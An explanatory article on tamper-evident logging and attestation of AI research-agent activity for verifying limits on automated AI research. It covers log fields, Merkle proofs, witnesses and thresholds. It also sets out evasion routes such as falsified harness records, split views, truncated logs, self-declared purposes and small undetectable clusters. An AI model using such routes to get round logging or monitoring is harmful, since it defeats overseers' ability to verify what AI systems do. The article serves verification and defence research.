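# Tamper-evident logging and attestation of AI agent activity inside data centers

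## The question these records are meant to answer

Tamper-evident logging of AI agents is a proposed way for a government or company to show outsiders what the AI systems in its data centers have been working on. A log is tamper-evident if a checker can detect later changes to it, even if nothing prevents them. The proposal is part of a wider debate about limits on automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. No treaty imposing such limits is in force, and nobody has deployed a complete logging system for one.

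The case for limiting AI development rests mostly on how fast AI is advancing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since that summer, chiefly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The last step of his plan is coordination between rival governments, and he names verifying compliance as a challenge. Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to hold back their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

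### Why the evidence has to come from inside

As long as people do most AI research, a checker can learn about it from them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers who matter at the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview, and some of them might blow the whistle. Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at the work, a research project will need only compute. A checker would then have to look for evidence in the machines that ran the project.

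Measurements from outside the machines do not answer this question. A power meter can show that a data center is busy, and patterns in power draw or memory traffic may help distinguish training a model from everyday use. But an agreement would probably have to distinguish between kinds of research, and Scher doubts that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would correspond to such signals. The same accelerators (AI chips) can serve customers in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon.

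Sending in a trusted visitor who reports back is not enough either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access to Anthropic and found its models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word, which a rival state is unlikely to do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* states that self-reporting does not replace external verification, and lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among the possible remedies.

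The literature calls the two sides prover and verifier. The prover is the state or developer that runs the data center and must show that it complies. The verifier checks the prover's claims and may be a rival state, an international body or an auditor. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), the prover must show, without revealing proprietary information to the verifier, that no undeclared workload ran on its cluster.

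Logs help only at sites the verifier knows about, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem of all. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, an amount that no known method could reliably detect.

### What a research agent does

A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI research tasks over many steps. Its core language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, acts on that text. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the task and the results so far, and sends it to the model. The reply may contain a tool call, a structured request to edit a file, run a script or start a job. The harness carries out the request, adds the outcome to the prompt and calls the model again.

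Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In one project, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. Working in parallel, they proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment.

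Such work leaves behind prompts, tool calls, code changes and launched jobs. The launched jobs matter most when counting compute, because one short tool call can start a training run on hundreds of accelerators.

### An invented site and two rules

Suppose a developer declares a site of 100,000 accelerators, roughly the scale for which Cankaya and colleagues design their equipment. The site is invented, as are the two rules below. Of its accelerators, 20,000 run the developer's own research agents, and each of these produces 1,000 output tokens (fragments of words) a second. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day that makes

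20,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 1.73 trillion tokens.

A person reading ten tokens a second without sleep would need about 5,500 years to get through one day's output.

Rule A allows at most 20% of the site's compute for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable, as opposed to serving customers or doing safety work with little effect on capability. Compute is counted in accelerator-hours, each being one chip available or in use for one hour. The site has 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day, so Rule A permits 480,000 a day for capabilities research. The 20,000 accelerators that run the agents use exactly that many. If all the agents do capabilities research, running them uses the whole allowance, leaving none for experiments on the other 80,000 chips.

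Rule B bars a new model from capabilities research for its first 14 days, the same length as the wait Anthropic adopted for itself in November 2026.

### One entry in the log

Here is an invented entry from that site for one tool call by an agent running R5, a model the developer finished on 1 March 2027.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,211,907; 9 March 2027, 14:22:09 UTC | Fixes the entry's place in the sequence |
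| Agent run | 7731, started by run 7702 | Links the agent to the one that delegated the task |
| Model requested / reported | R5 / R5, build 0312 | Rule B |
| Prompt | Hash 9c41…e0 | Fingerprint of everything the model received |
| Tool call | launch_job | The action |
| Arguments | train.py, 512 accelerators, 6 hours | Rule A: 3,072 accelerator-hours |
| Code change | Hash before 17aa…3d, after b20f…84 | Identifies the exact script |
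| Permission | Project P-118, policy version 3, allowed | Shows which rule let the call through |
| Declared purpose | Safety research | Rules A and B |
| Result | Job 60518 started | Connects the call to the job scheduler |
| Previous entry | Hash 5e7d…19 | Chains the entries together |
| Signature | Site logging key 4 | Origin |

Most of these fields already have counterparts in software for ordinary agents. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links a tool call to its session, the plan behind it and the permission that allowed it. The logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records two model names because the name a user requests may not always refer to the same underlying model. This is a serious problem for Rule B because a developer could put new weights behind an old name, and the 14 days would never start.

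The entry holds hashes instead of text because a complete log can contain the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it a high-value target, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns. Who writes the records is also an open question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the research agent keeps the append-only records of its own run, including the cost of each model call.

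### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a whole training script. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an input that is hard to guess. Anyone who kept a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

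In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. An edit to entry 500 changes that entry's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so a forger must also rewrite every later entry to hide the edit. A forger who controls the whole log can do this undetected unless someone else holds a recent hash from it.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these data, but not that the data are true.

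A commitment is a hash that the prover gives the verifier now, binding the prover to data it may have to reveal later. For example, a developer could send the verifier one hash for each hour of logs. Three months later, the verifier picks an hour and demands the log. If the developer has changed anything in it, the hashes will not match. Until then, the verifier learns almost nothing about the contents, provided they are hard to guess. The verifier could guess a purpose field by hashing "safety research" and comparing the result, so the prover adds a secret random number before hashing. Cankaya and colleagues propose commitments of this kind for all traffic in and out of a data center. The prover would store the traffic and, when challenged, send the data to a separate facility that checks them without showing them to the verifier.

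### When a claim can be checked

These tools protect records, but somebody still has to decide what the records should settle. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before any verdict:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the records that would settle it, obtainable from named writers;
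- the rule for deciding.

A checkable claim under Rule B might be that from 1 to 14 March 2027, no agent running R5 at the declared site took part in capabilities research as version 2 of the agreement defines it. The claim would name the agent logs, which the developer writes, and a record of running jobs, which another party writes. "Our agent is safe" and "our automated research stays within the agreed limits" are clearly not checkable claims.

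An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one authentic action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action within its scope and all of those actions met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

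Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the mail gateway logged a delivery but the authorization server's complete log contains no approval, which is enough to contradict the claim. For another, the server's log for the relevant hour no longer exists. The verdict for that email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error because the approval may have been given and its record lost. They have not yet tested the method on real systems.

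Rule B fits this scheme directly. Rule A needs a different decision rule because it limits a total, so one capabilities job can't settle the claim. Let *C* be the accelerator-hours in a day that the records establish as capabilities research, and *U* the hours whose use or purpose they leave unclear. The claim is contradicted if *C* exceeds 480,000 and supported if *C* + *U* is at most 480,000. If *C* is 450,000 and *U* is 50,000, the claim is undecidable, even though the unexplained hours are only about 2% of the site's total. An honest developer with slightly untidy records would get the same result, so an agreement would have to settle who bears the uncertainty when records are incomplete. Zhao and colleagues leave that question open.

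### Five properties that are easy to confuse

To support a claim under either rule, a record must be unaltered, come from its stated source, be accurate, be complete, and indicate the purpose of the activity. Having one of these properties does not guarantee that a record has the next.

An unaltered log can still come from the wrong place. A developer could run a few well-behaved agents on a small office cluster, hash-chain the entries, and hand them over as the log of the declared site. Every hash would match, but the entries would describe other machines.

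A record from the right source can still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs aider inserted a sentence the model had never produced, and in 14 others it left out the model's reply. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

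An accurate record can also be incomplete, even when nobody cheats. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Nothing in such a record is false, and a reader cannot see that anything is missing. Signatures cannot fix this because they cover only the entries that exist. Zhao and colleagues prove this limit for a simple model of an audit.

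Even a complete record may not show why the work was done. To measure what its models can do, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and has it make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A developer that only wanted cheaper training could ask for the same work, and the two logs might be identical. The job that R5 launched on 9 March raises the same problem. It falls inside the 14 days, and whether it broke Rule B depends on a purpose field that the developer filled in itself.

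## From recording training runs to recording research agents, 2023–2026

The early proposals for monitoring AI chips had no field for a job's purpose because they aimed to catch a single huge training run, the kind that produces a new frontier model, and a run of that size is hard to disguise. Changes in the work have since changed what a log has to record. Once agents do much of the research, a cap on large training runs leaves a good part of that research unrestricted.

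### Snapshots of one big run

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described a system in three parts. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how the run had produced those weights. Governments would track the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of unrecorded chips.

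Occasional snapshots are enough because a big run leaves so many of them. Suppose each chip saves one a day and an inspector examines one in every 100,000, picked at random (both numbers are invented). A run on 10,000 chips for 30 days leaves 300,000 snapshots, and the chance that the inspector misses them all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 5%.

The job that R5 launched on 9 March used 512 accelerators for six hours. It leaves about 128 snapshots, and the inspector misses it 99.9% of the time. Snapshots from the chips running R5 itself would be even less informative, because they would show the same weights if R5 were answering customers.

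### From runs to workloads

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that companies that rent out AI chips could secure their customers' models, keep records, verify who the customers are and what they do, and cut off those who break the rules. The records would hold high-level facts, such as how much compute each customer used. They would help a government find out who is renting enough chips to train a frontier model. They would help less when a developer owns its data center, because the developer would then keep the records about itself.

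*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, along with ways to evade each. Some of the methods need no cooperation from the suspected state, while others need its permission or depend on rules about the hardware.

Three long surveys followed in 2025. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave rough estimates of the feasibility and development time of various mechanisms, including limits on the bandwidth between chips. Baker and colleagues considered the use of finished models as well as their training. One of their examples is a rule that states may deploy a powerful model widely only after evaluating its risks to international security. They argue that, whatever the rule, much of the verifier's work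 is identifying the models, data and code that the prover used in order to test them.

The verifier has to establish that the prover's declared workloads are described accurately and comply with the rule. It also has to rule out undeclared workloads on known chips and the existence of chips it does not know about. Even a perfect check would only show compliance with the technical rule. For example, proof that capabilities research used 19% of a site's compute would not show that a 20% limit was safe.

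Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also argues that investing in verification today can shape which agreements are politically possible later. The survey compares two approaches to checking computations whose contents stay confidential.

Records of totals may be too coarse for this work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's total training compute and the split between training and inference (running a finished model) reveal little about whether a prover follows detailed rules. It therefore requires evidence about each workload.

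### Why a cap on training was no longer enough

AI improves partly through larger training runs and partly through software, meaning better algorithms, data and harnesses that get more out of the same chips. A cap on training runs limits only the first source of progress. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) uses the term "software overhang" for the unused software improvements that would accumulate under such a cap. These improvements could produce a sudden burst of progress once regulators approved a new training run, and a rival could steal them before then. They could accumulate quickly at a company like Anthropic, where agents write most of the code.

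Several proposals came out in the second half of 2026. On 9 July, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario built around its recommended policy, Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other. They delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040 and make all AI research public. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, then the whole world temporarily pauses new training runs.

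Later that month, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not say what pacing would involve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took pacing to mean moderating when a country develops AI above a given capability level. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a more conditional approach in which policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP's approach would require more from logs, which would have to identify particular research activities and show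 where the freed compute went.

IFP also examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but limited evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's own benchmarking pointed to a faster trend with its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speedup as of August. METR's October finding of a speedup at Anthropic strengthens the letter's case. IFP's 23 recommendations include a fully verifiable data center, which a US government body and the industry would coordinate.

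Lifland's proposal of 10 November is more modest. A company would regularly report how it divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland calls this verified compute allocation disclosure. He says, with medium confidence, that nearly every pacing rule needs it, even one that never mentions compute, because a company can get around almost any rule by breaking it on machines that nobody is effectively monitoring.

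Compliance with a waiting period like Rule B is hard to audit. The auditor must tell internal workloads from external ones and confirm that no internal workload runs the restricted model. It must also check that a model officially serving customers is not doing research that the company then brings back inside, and that the company is not using another developer's public model for the same purpose. These checks work only if the auditor can account for all the compute.

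In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

### The log that Dean and Larsen propose

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a log for such disclosures and published it on 17 November. Each company would keep a database that accounts for all the compute it uses. Every entry gives the accelerator-hours (GPU-hours in their wording), the type of chip and the time window. The remaining fields depend on the type of workload:

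| Workload | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Feeds into training? | Pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner | – | Code and datasets | – | – | To the workloads and agents this process started; to the agent that started the job |
| External inference (serving customers) | API key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, except under zero data retention | Yes | – |
| Internal inference (including the company's own agents) | API key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, except under zero data retention | Yes | To the AI R&D jobs it launched |
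| Monitoring (such as checks for misuse) | Owner | Yes | Tokens | Yes, unless the input is under zero data retention | – | To the workloads it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the account behind a request. Under zero data retention, the company does not keep the prompts and replies, so there is no transcript to log.

The pointers make this a record of research agents as well as chips. In R5's case, agent run 7731 would appear as internal inference, with R5 as its model and a pointer to job 60518. The job would appear as R&D, with its owner, script, datasets, 3,072 accelerator-hours, and a pointer back to run 7731. The R&D entry has no model field, so an auditor checking Rule B must follow that pointer to discover that a nine-day-old model launched the job.

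Rule A depends on the same link. Dean and Larsen count any internal inference that serves capabilities work as capabilities compute, so if job 60518 is capabilities research, the hours R5 spent designing and launching it count too.

Because the two entries point to each other, an auditor can also compare them. If the job's entry lists run 7731 as its origin but the agent's entry lists no jobs, at least one entry is wrong. If a company deleted both entries, there would be no mismatch, and the auditor would have to notice the unaccounted-for accelerator-hours instead.

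The format's internal inference entries point only to R&D jobs, so the entry for run 7702 would not show that it started run 7731. An auditor could miss this delegation unless the company also logged the program running the agents as an R&D process, whose entry does list the agents it started. The fields also include no hashes or signatures, so a company would need other means to make the record tamper-evident.

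To prepare a disclosure from the database, the company converts its counts of different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. It then sorts the workloads into capabilities and other work, with many borderline cases, and estimates how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the resulting shares about every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. In their example, capabilities R&D falls from 64% of compute to 19% under pacing, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

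The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a disguised capabilities project used 10% of the compute in that category, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including it. For a project using 1%, the chance would be 26%. Because the company supplies the description, a disguised project could still go undetected after being drawn.

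Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they argue extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A day later, in a post with the same title, they roughly estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A.

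### Whether to verify inference first

Plan A starts from a simpler record. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored compute does nothing except run permitted models. At a site restricted in this way, the R&D part of Dean and Larsen's database would contain no training jobs. Lui notes that *AI 2040* recommends verifying inference first and training later.

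The case for this order is partly technical. A verifier can pick a few replies at random and have someone recompute them from the same model and prompt. Cryptographic proofs could also be used to check replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work toward letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Inference also needs to move far less data between groups of chips than training does. Suppose a rack of chips may send 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. At that rate, sending one full update of a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours. Compressed updates would go faster, so the limit would slow training without necessarily stopping it.

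Such measures might also be ready sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers steps such as erasing the chips' memory every few minutes and recomputing outputs to look for hidden messages. According to the paper, any one of several such steps would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developing a way around them would take at least a year, though that figure is a guess. It also assumes no rapid AI-driven research, whereas the case for pacing is based on the fear that such research will happen.

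There is also an economic argument for verifying inference first. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that the verification tools are not ready to deploy, so states that agreed to pause training now would probably have to close their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. Once the tools are ready, the data centers could reopen and serve customers while the pause continued. A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* also favors starting with inference, and suggests auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

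Lui objects to devoting all or most technical and political effort to inference-only verification, but does not call it useless or argue for going straight to training verification. Training verification would check, for example, that a run stays below an agreed amount of compute. Lui considers it arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

Not everyone who favors pacing AI development wants to pause it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's second essay on the subject, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. A government that shares Amodei's view would want an agreement that lets some training continue, so a system that can verify only the absence of training would be of limited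 use to it.

A pause also leaves the chips in place. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", a large stock of compute kept out of capabilities research but able to return to it quickly if the agreement broke down. Larsen suggests exploring a version of the plan that limits compute more and algorithms less.

Research agents pose a more basic problem, because running one is inference. At the hypothetical site, the 20,000 accelerators running agents would pass an inference-only check as long as they ran a permitted model. The check would still slow research, since the agents could not train anything on the other 80,000 chips. But they could keep writing code and designing experiments, and the developer could run the small experiments on a cluster too small to detect. The agents could also produce training data for use elsewhere, so the field that records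 whether inference feeds into training is valuable.

The check also would not show whether Rule B had been followed. R5 may serve customers from its first day, so the list of permitted models would have to include it from the start. Recomputing one of its replies would confirm that R5 produced it, but would not show whether a customer or a research agent had sent the request.

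## Tamper-evident logs and who keeps them

Only the developer's log could show whether a customer or a research agent sent that request to R5, and the developer runs the machines that store the log. A verifier therefore needs a way to check whether the developer has changed an entry since writing it.

Nobody can change a tamper-proof log, and no log on the prover's own disks meets that standard. A tamper-resistant log makes changes difficult, for example by keeping entries on a device that can add data but not overwrite it. Its users have to trust the device to work as intended, even though it is in the prover's building. A tamper-evident log only makes changes detectable. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, chose detection because they thought it impractical to stop an untrusted keeper from altering or destroying records it holds. They also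 stress that somebody has to audit the log, because a keeper who knows that nobody will ever audit an entry can change it without being caught.

### From a chain to a tree

Each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the previous entry. To check an old entry, someone who holds only the latest hash must therefore recompute every hash from that entry onward.

Checking an entry in a hash chain takes a lot of data at a large site. The entry for R5's tool call at 14:22 was number 48,211,907. If the numbering restarts at midnight, the site writes about 80 million entries a day, the size of the log that Crosby and Wallach tested. In a hash chain that long, checking one random entry takes 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes at 20 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's structure, a version of the Merkle tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

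To build a Merkle tree, the keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains. That last hash is the root. For eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                     R8
             /                \
         H1234                H5678
        /     \              /     \
      H12     H34          H56     H78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
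    H1  H2  H3  H4       H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H6 is the hash of entry 6, H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined, and R8 is the root of all eight entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies essentially the same tree for public logs of website certificates and credits it to Crosby and Wallach. Its logs put a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

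An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the verifier holds R8 and asks for entry 6. The prover sends the entry and three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The verifier then

1. hashes entry 6 to get H6;
2. combines H5 and H6 to get H56;
3. combines H56 and H78 to get H5678;
4. combines H1234 and H5678, and compares the result with R8.

If the two match, entry 6 was in the log when the prover issued R8. Changing one character of the entry would change H6 and every hash above it. The verifier has seen only hashes computed from the other seven entries.

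Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one hash to the proof. The invented site would write a billion entries in about 12 days, and a proof for a log of that size needs about 30 hashes because 2^30 is just over a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 960 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log for agents on personal computers and reports proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the 14 hashes expected for a log of that size.

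A consistency proof shows that the prover has only added entries to the log. Suppose the verifier received a root R6 when the log had six entries, and receives R8 when it has eight. R6 is the hash of H1234 and H56 joined. The prover sends H1234, H56 and H78. The verifier hashes H1234 with H56 and should get R6. It then hashes H56 with H78, hashes H1234 with the result, and should get R8. If both roots match, they were computed from the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries haven't changed. If the prover had edited entry 2 after sending R6, H1234 would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both roots. For a billion entries, a consistency proof contains at most 31 hashes.

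Crosby and Wallach also let each hash in the tree include a summary of the entries below it. For example, a bank could store the largest payment in each branch and then prove that it had listed every payment above a certain amount. At the invented site, each hash could include the total accelerator-hours that the developer declared as capabilities research in the entries below. The root would then commit the developer to a daily total for Rule A, and a verifier could open any branch and check its sums, but the total would be accurate only if the developer had declared the purposes accurately.

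### What the prover can still do

A root binds the developer only once someone else holds it. R5 launched its job at 14:22:09, so if the developer hands over a root every hour on the hour, it has almost 38 minutes to change the purpose field from capabilities to safety research, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. Every later proof will then pass. Zhang says his system does not defend against someone with full control of the computer, who can stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree.

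At a data center, the prover controls the logging computer from the first day. Commercial designs usually assume a milder threat. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) assumes an attacker who breaks into the logging computer at some point and then tries to change older entries. Crosby and Wallach never trust the log's keeper, but they do trust the programs that send events to the log, at least at the time of sending. Under a treaty, the prover would own those programs too, and could make them leave events out.

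The prover can also cut off the end of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain detected the edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. Sealing every 100 events under a Merkle root made changes to the last entry detectable in the test, but it would not help if the prover discarded everything after the last root that an outsider holds.

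In a split view, the developer keeps two logs, one with job 60518 and one without, and shows them to different verifiers. This is harder to notice because each log is internally consistent. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of the ten splits, but comparison with roots published elsewhere detected all of them.

### Checkpoints, witnesses and comparison

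Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs, has the same weakness. A certificate proves a website's identity, so a certification authority that issues one to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as, say, a bank. The logs let site owners look for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log could defeat this auditing by showing different views to different people, and they leave the remedies to other documents. The usual ones are published checkpoints, witnesses, and comparison between observers.

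A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's size, its root and the time. The keeper issues one at regular intervals and publishes it where everyone will see the same copy. Crosby and Wallach mention newspapers as one possible place.

Witnesses are independent parties that countersign checkpoints without needing to read the log's entries. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs the next only after receiving a consistency proof between the two.

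Observers can also exchange the checkpoints they have received, which is called gossip. If no consistency proof can connect two of these checkpoints, the keeper's signatures on both prove that it signed conflicting versions of the log. The keeper cannot reconcile the versions afterwards because each later checkpoint can extend only one of them, so observers can still detect the conflict if they compare checkpoints months later.

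### Who holds what

An agreement between states would have to settle who keeps each part of the system. One sensible division is this:

| Item | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full entries | Prover | They contain its secrets |
| Random numbers added before hashing | Prover, until it reveals an entry | With them, a verifier could guess short fields |
| Checkpoints | Prover and every witness | They are small and reveal little |
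| Prover's signing key | Prover, inside a secure chip | Anyone else who had it could sign false entries in the prover's name |
| Witness keys | Each witness, on its own territory | A prover that obtained them could countersign its own log |

The separation between the prover and the witnesses matters most. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft standard for commercial agent logs, has the company that runs the agent sign each record and an independent custodian keep the log. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if one organization plays both roles. If the company and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or alter evidence without anyone noticing. A close ally of the prover would therefore make a poor sole custodian.

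If only the prover holds the full entries, it could destroy them just after the verifier asks for them and blame a fire. The checkpoint would still prove that the entries existed, but nobody could recover them from it. One solution is to store an encrypted copy with a neutral state while the prover keeps the decryption keys. The prover could still refuse to decrypt, but it could no longer claim that an accident had destroyed the entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so that an operator can open three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. However, all the keys for a batch derive from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

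The witnesses' computers do not have to be at the data center, because each needs only the checkpoints and the proofs that link them. If the site issues a 200-byte checkpoint every hour, a year of checkpoints and proofs comes to about 12 megabytes, so each witness can work from its own capital city. A machine on site could countersign checkpoints within seconds, which would leave the prover less time to rewrite recent entries. But it would be in a building that the prover guards, and the prover would worry that it might send other information back to the witness.

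Checkpoints reveal how many actions the agents took each hour, because they show how much the log has grown. Emirdag recommends guarding such figures as strictly as the records themselves.

### Five witnesses and a threshold of three

Suppose states A to E act as witnesses for the invented site, and a checkpoint counts once three of them have countersigned it. The developer shows A and B the true log, and shows D and E a copy without job 60518. All four sign in good faith, which gives each version two signatures. If C secretly works with the developer and signs both, each version has three signatures and both count. One dishonest witness is therefore enough to defeat a three-of-five threshold.

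In general, two groups of *t* witnesses drawn from *n* have at least 2*t* − *n* members in common, and only a dishonest witness would sign two conflicting versions. For five witnesses this gives:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be absent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

If four of the five witnesses had to sign each checkpoint, the developer would need three accomplices among them. But any two witnesses could then block every checkpoint by refusing to sign, so a rival state and one ally among the five could make a compliant developer look guilty. The agreement could require any witness that refuses to sign to publish the two checkpoints it could not reconcile. An innocent developer could then respond by publishing the consistency proof, which anyone can check.

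Thresholds matter a great deal on the web because a browser may see one checkpoint and have no practical way to ask everyone else what they saw. Five states form only ten pairs, so they can compare checkpoints directly. If A and D compare a single checkpoint from after the split, they will discover the split whatever C does. For a treaty with few parties, a threshold of three with compulsory comparison looks better than a threshold of four without it, though the threshold would still be useful for settling when a checkpoint became binding. The state that most distrusts the developer should also be a witness, so that it does not have to rely on anyone else's signature.

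If E withdraws, four witnesses remain. With the threshold still at three, a split view takes two dishonest witnesses, but only one witness can be absent. If relations are bad enough for E to leave, a second departure is plausible, and the remaining three would then each have a veto. The threshold must still stay above half the number of witnesses. Lowering it to two would allow more absences, but with four witnesses the developer could then show A and B one log and C and D another, and both logs would reach the threshold even if every witness were honest.

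Naming replacements in advance would be safer. A new witness could start from the latest checkpoint that the others had countersigned. E's key would stop counting from a stated checkpoint onward, but its earlier signatures would remain valid. The log should also record these changes, as Emirdag requires for changes of the operator's signing key. Otherwise, the developer and a later verifier could disagree about whose signatures counted on a given day.

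### How long to keep the records

States could keep every checkpoint indefinitely because the files are so small. Full entries take far more space, so an agreement would need to specify how long to keep them. Among the commercial drafts, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, while Emirdag's sets retention categories of one to seven years. These periods reflect financial regulation, audits and incident investigations.

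Investigating a breach of Rule B could take much longer than the 14 days the rule covers. Doubts about R5 might arise only when a former employee speaks up two years later, or when a successor model turns out better than the declared research can explain. It would be reasonable to keep the entries for at least as long as R5 or any model developed with its help remains in use.

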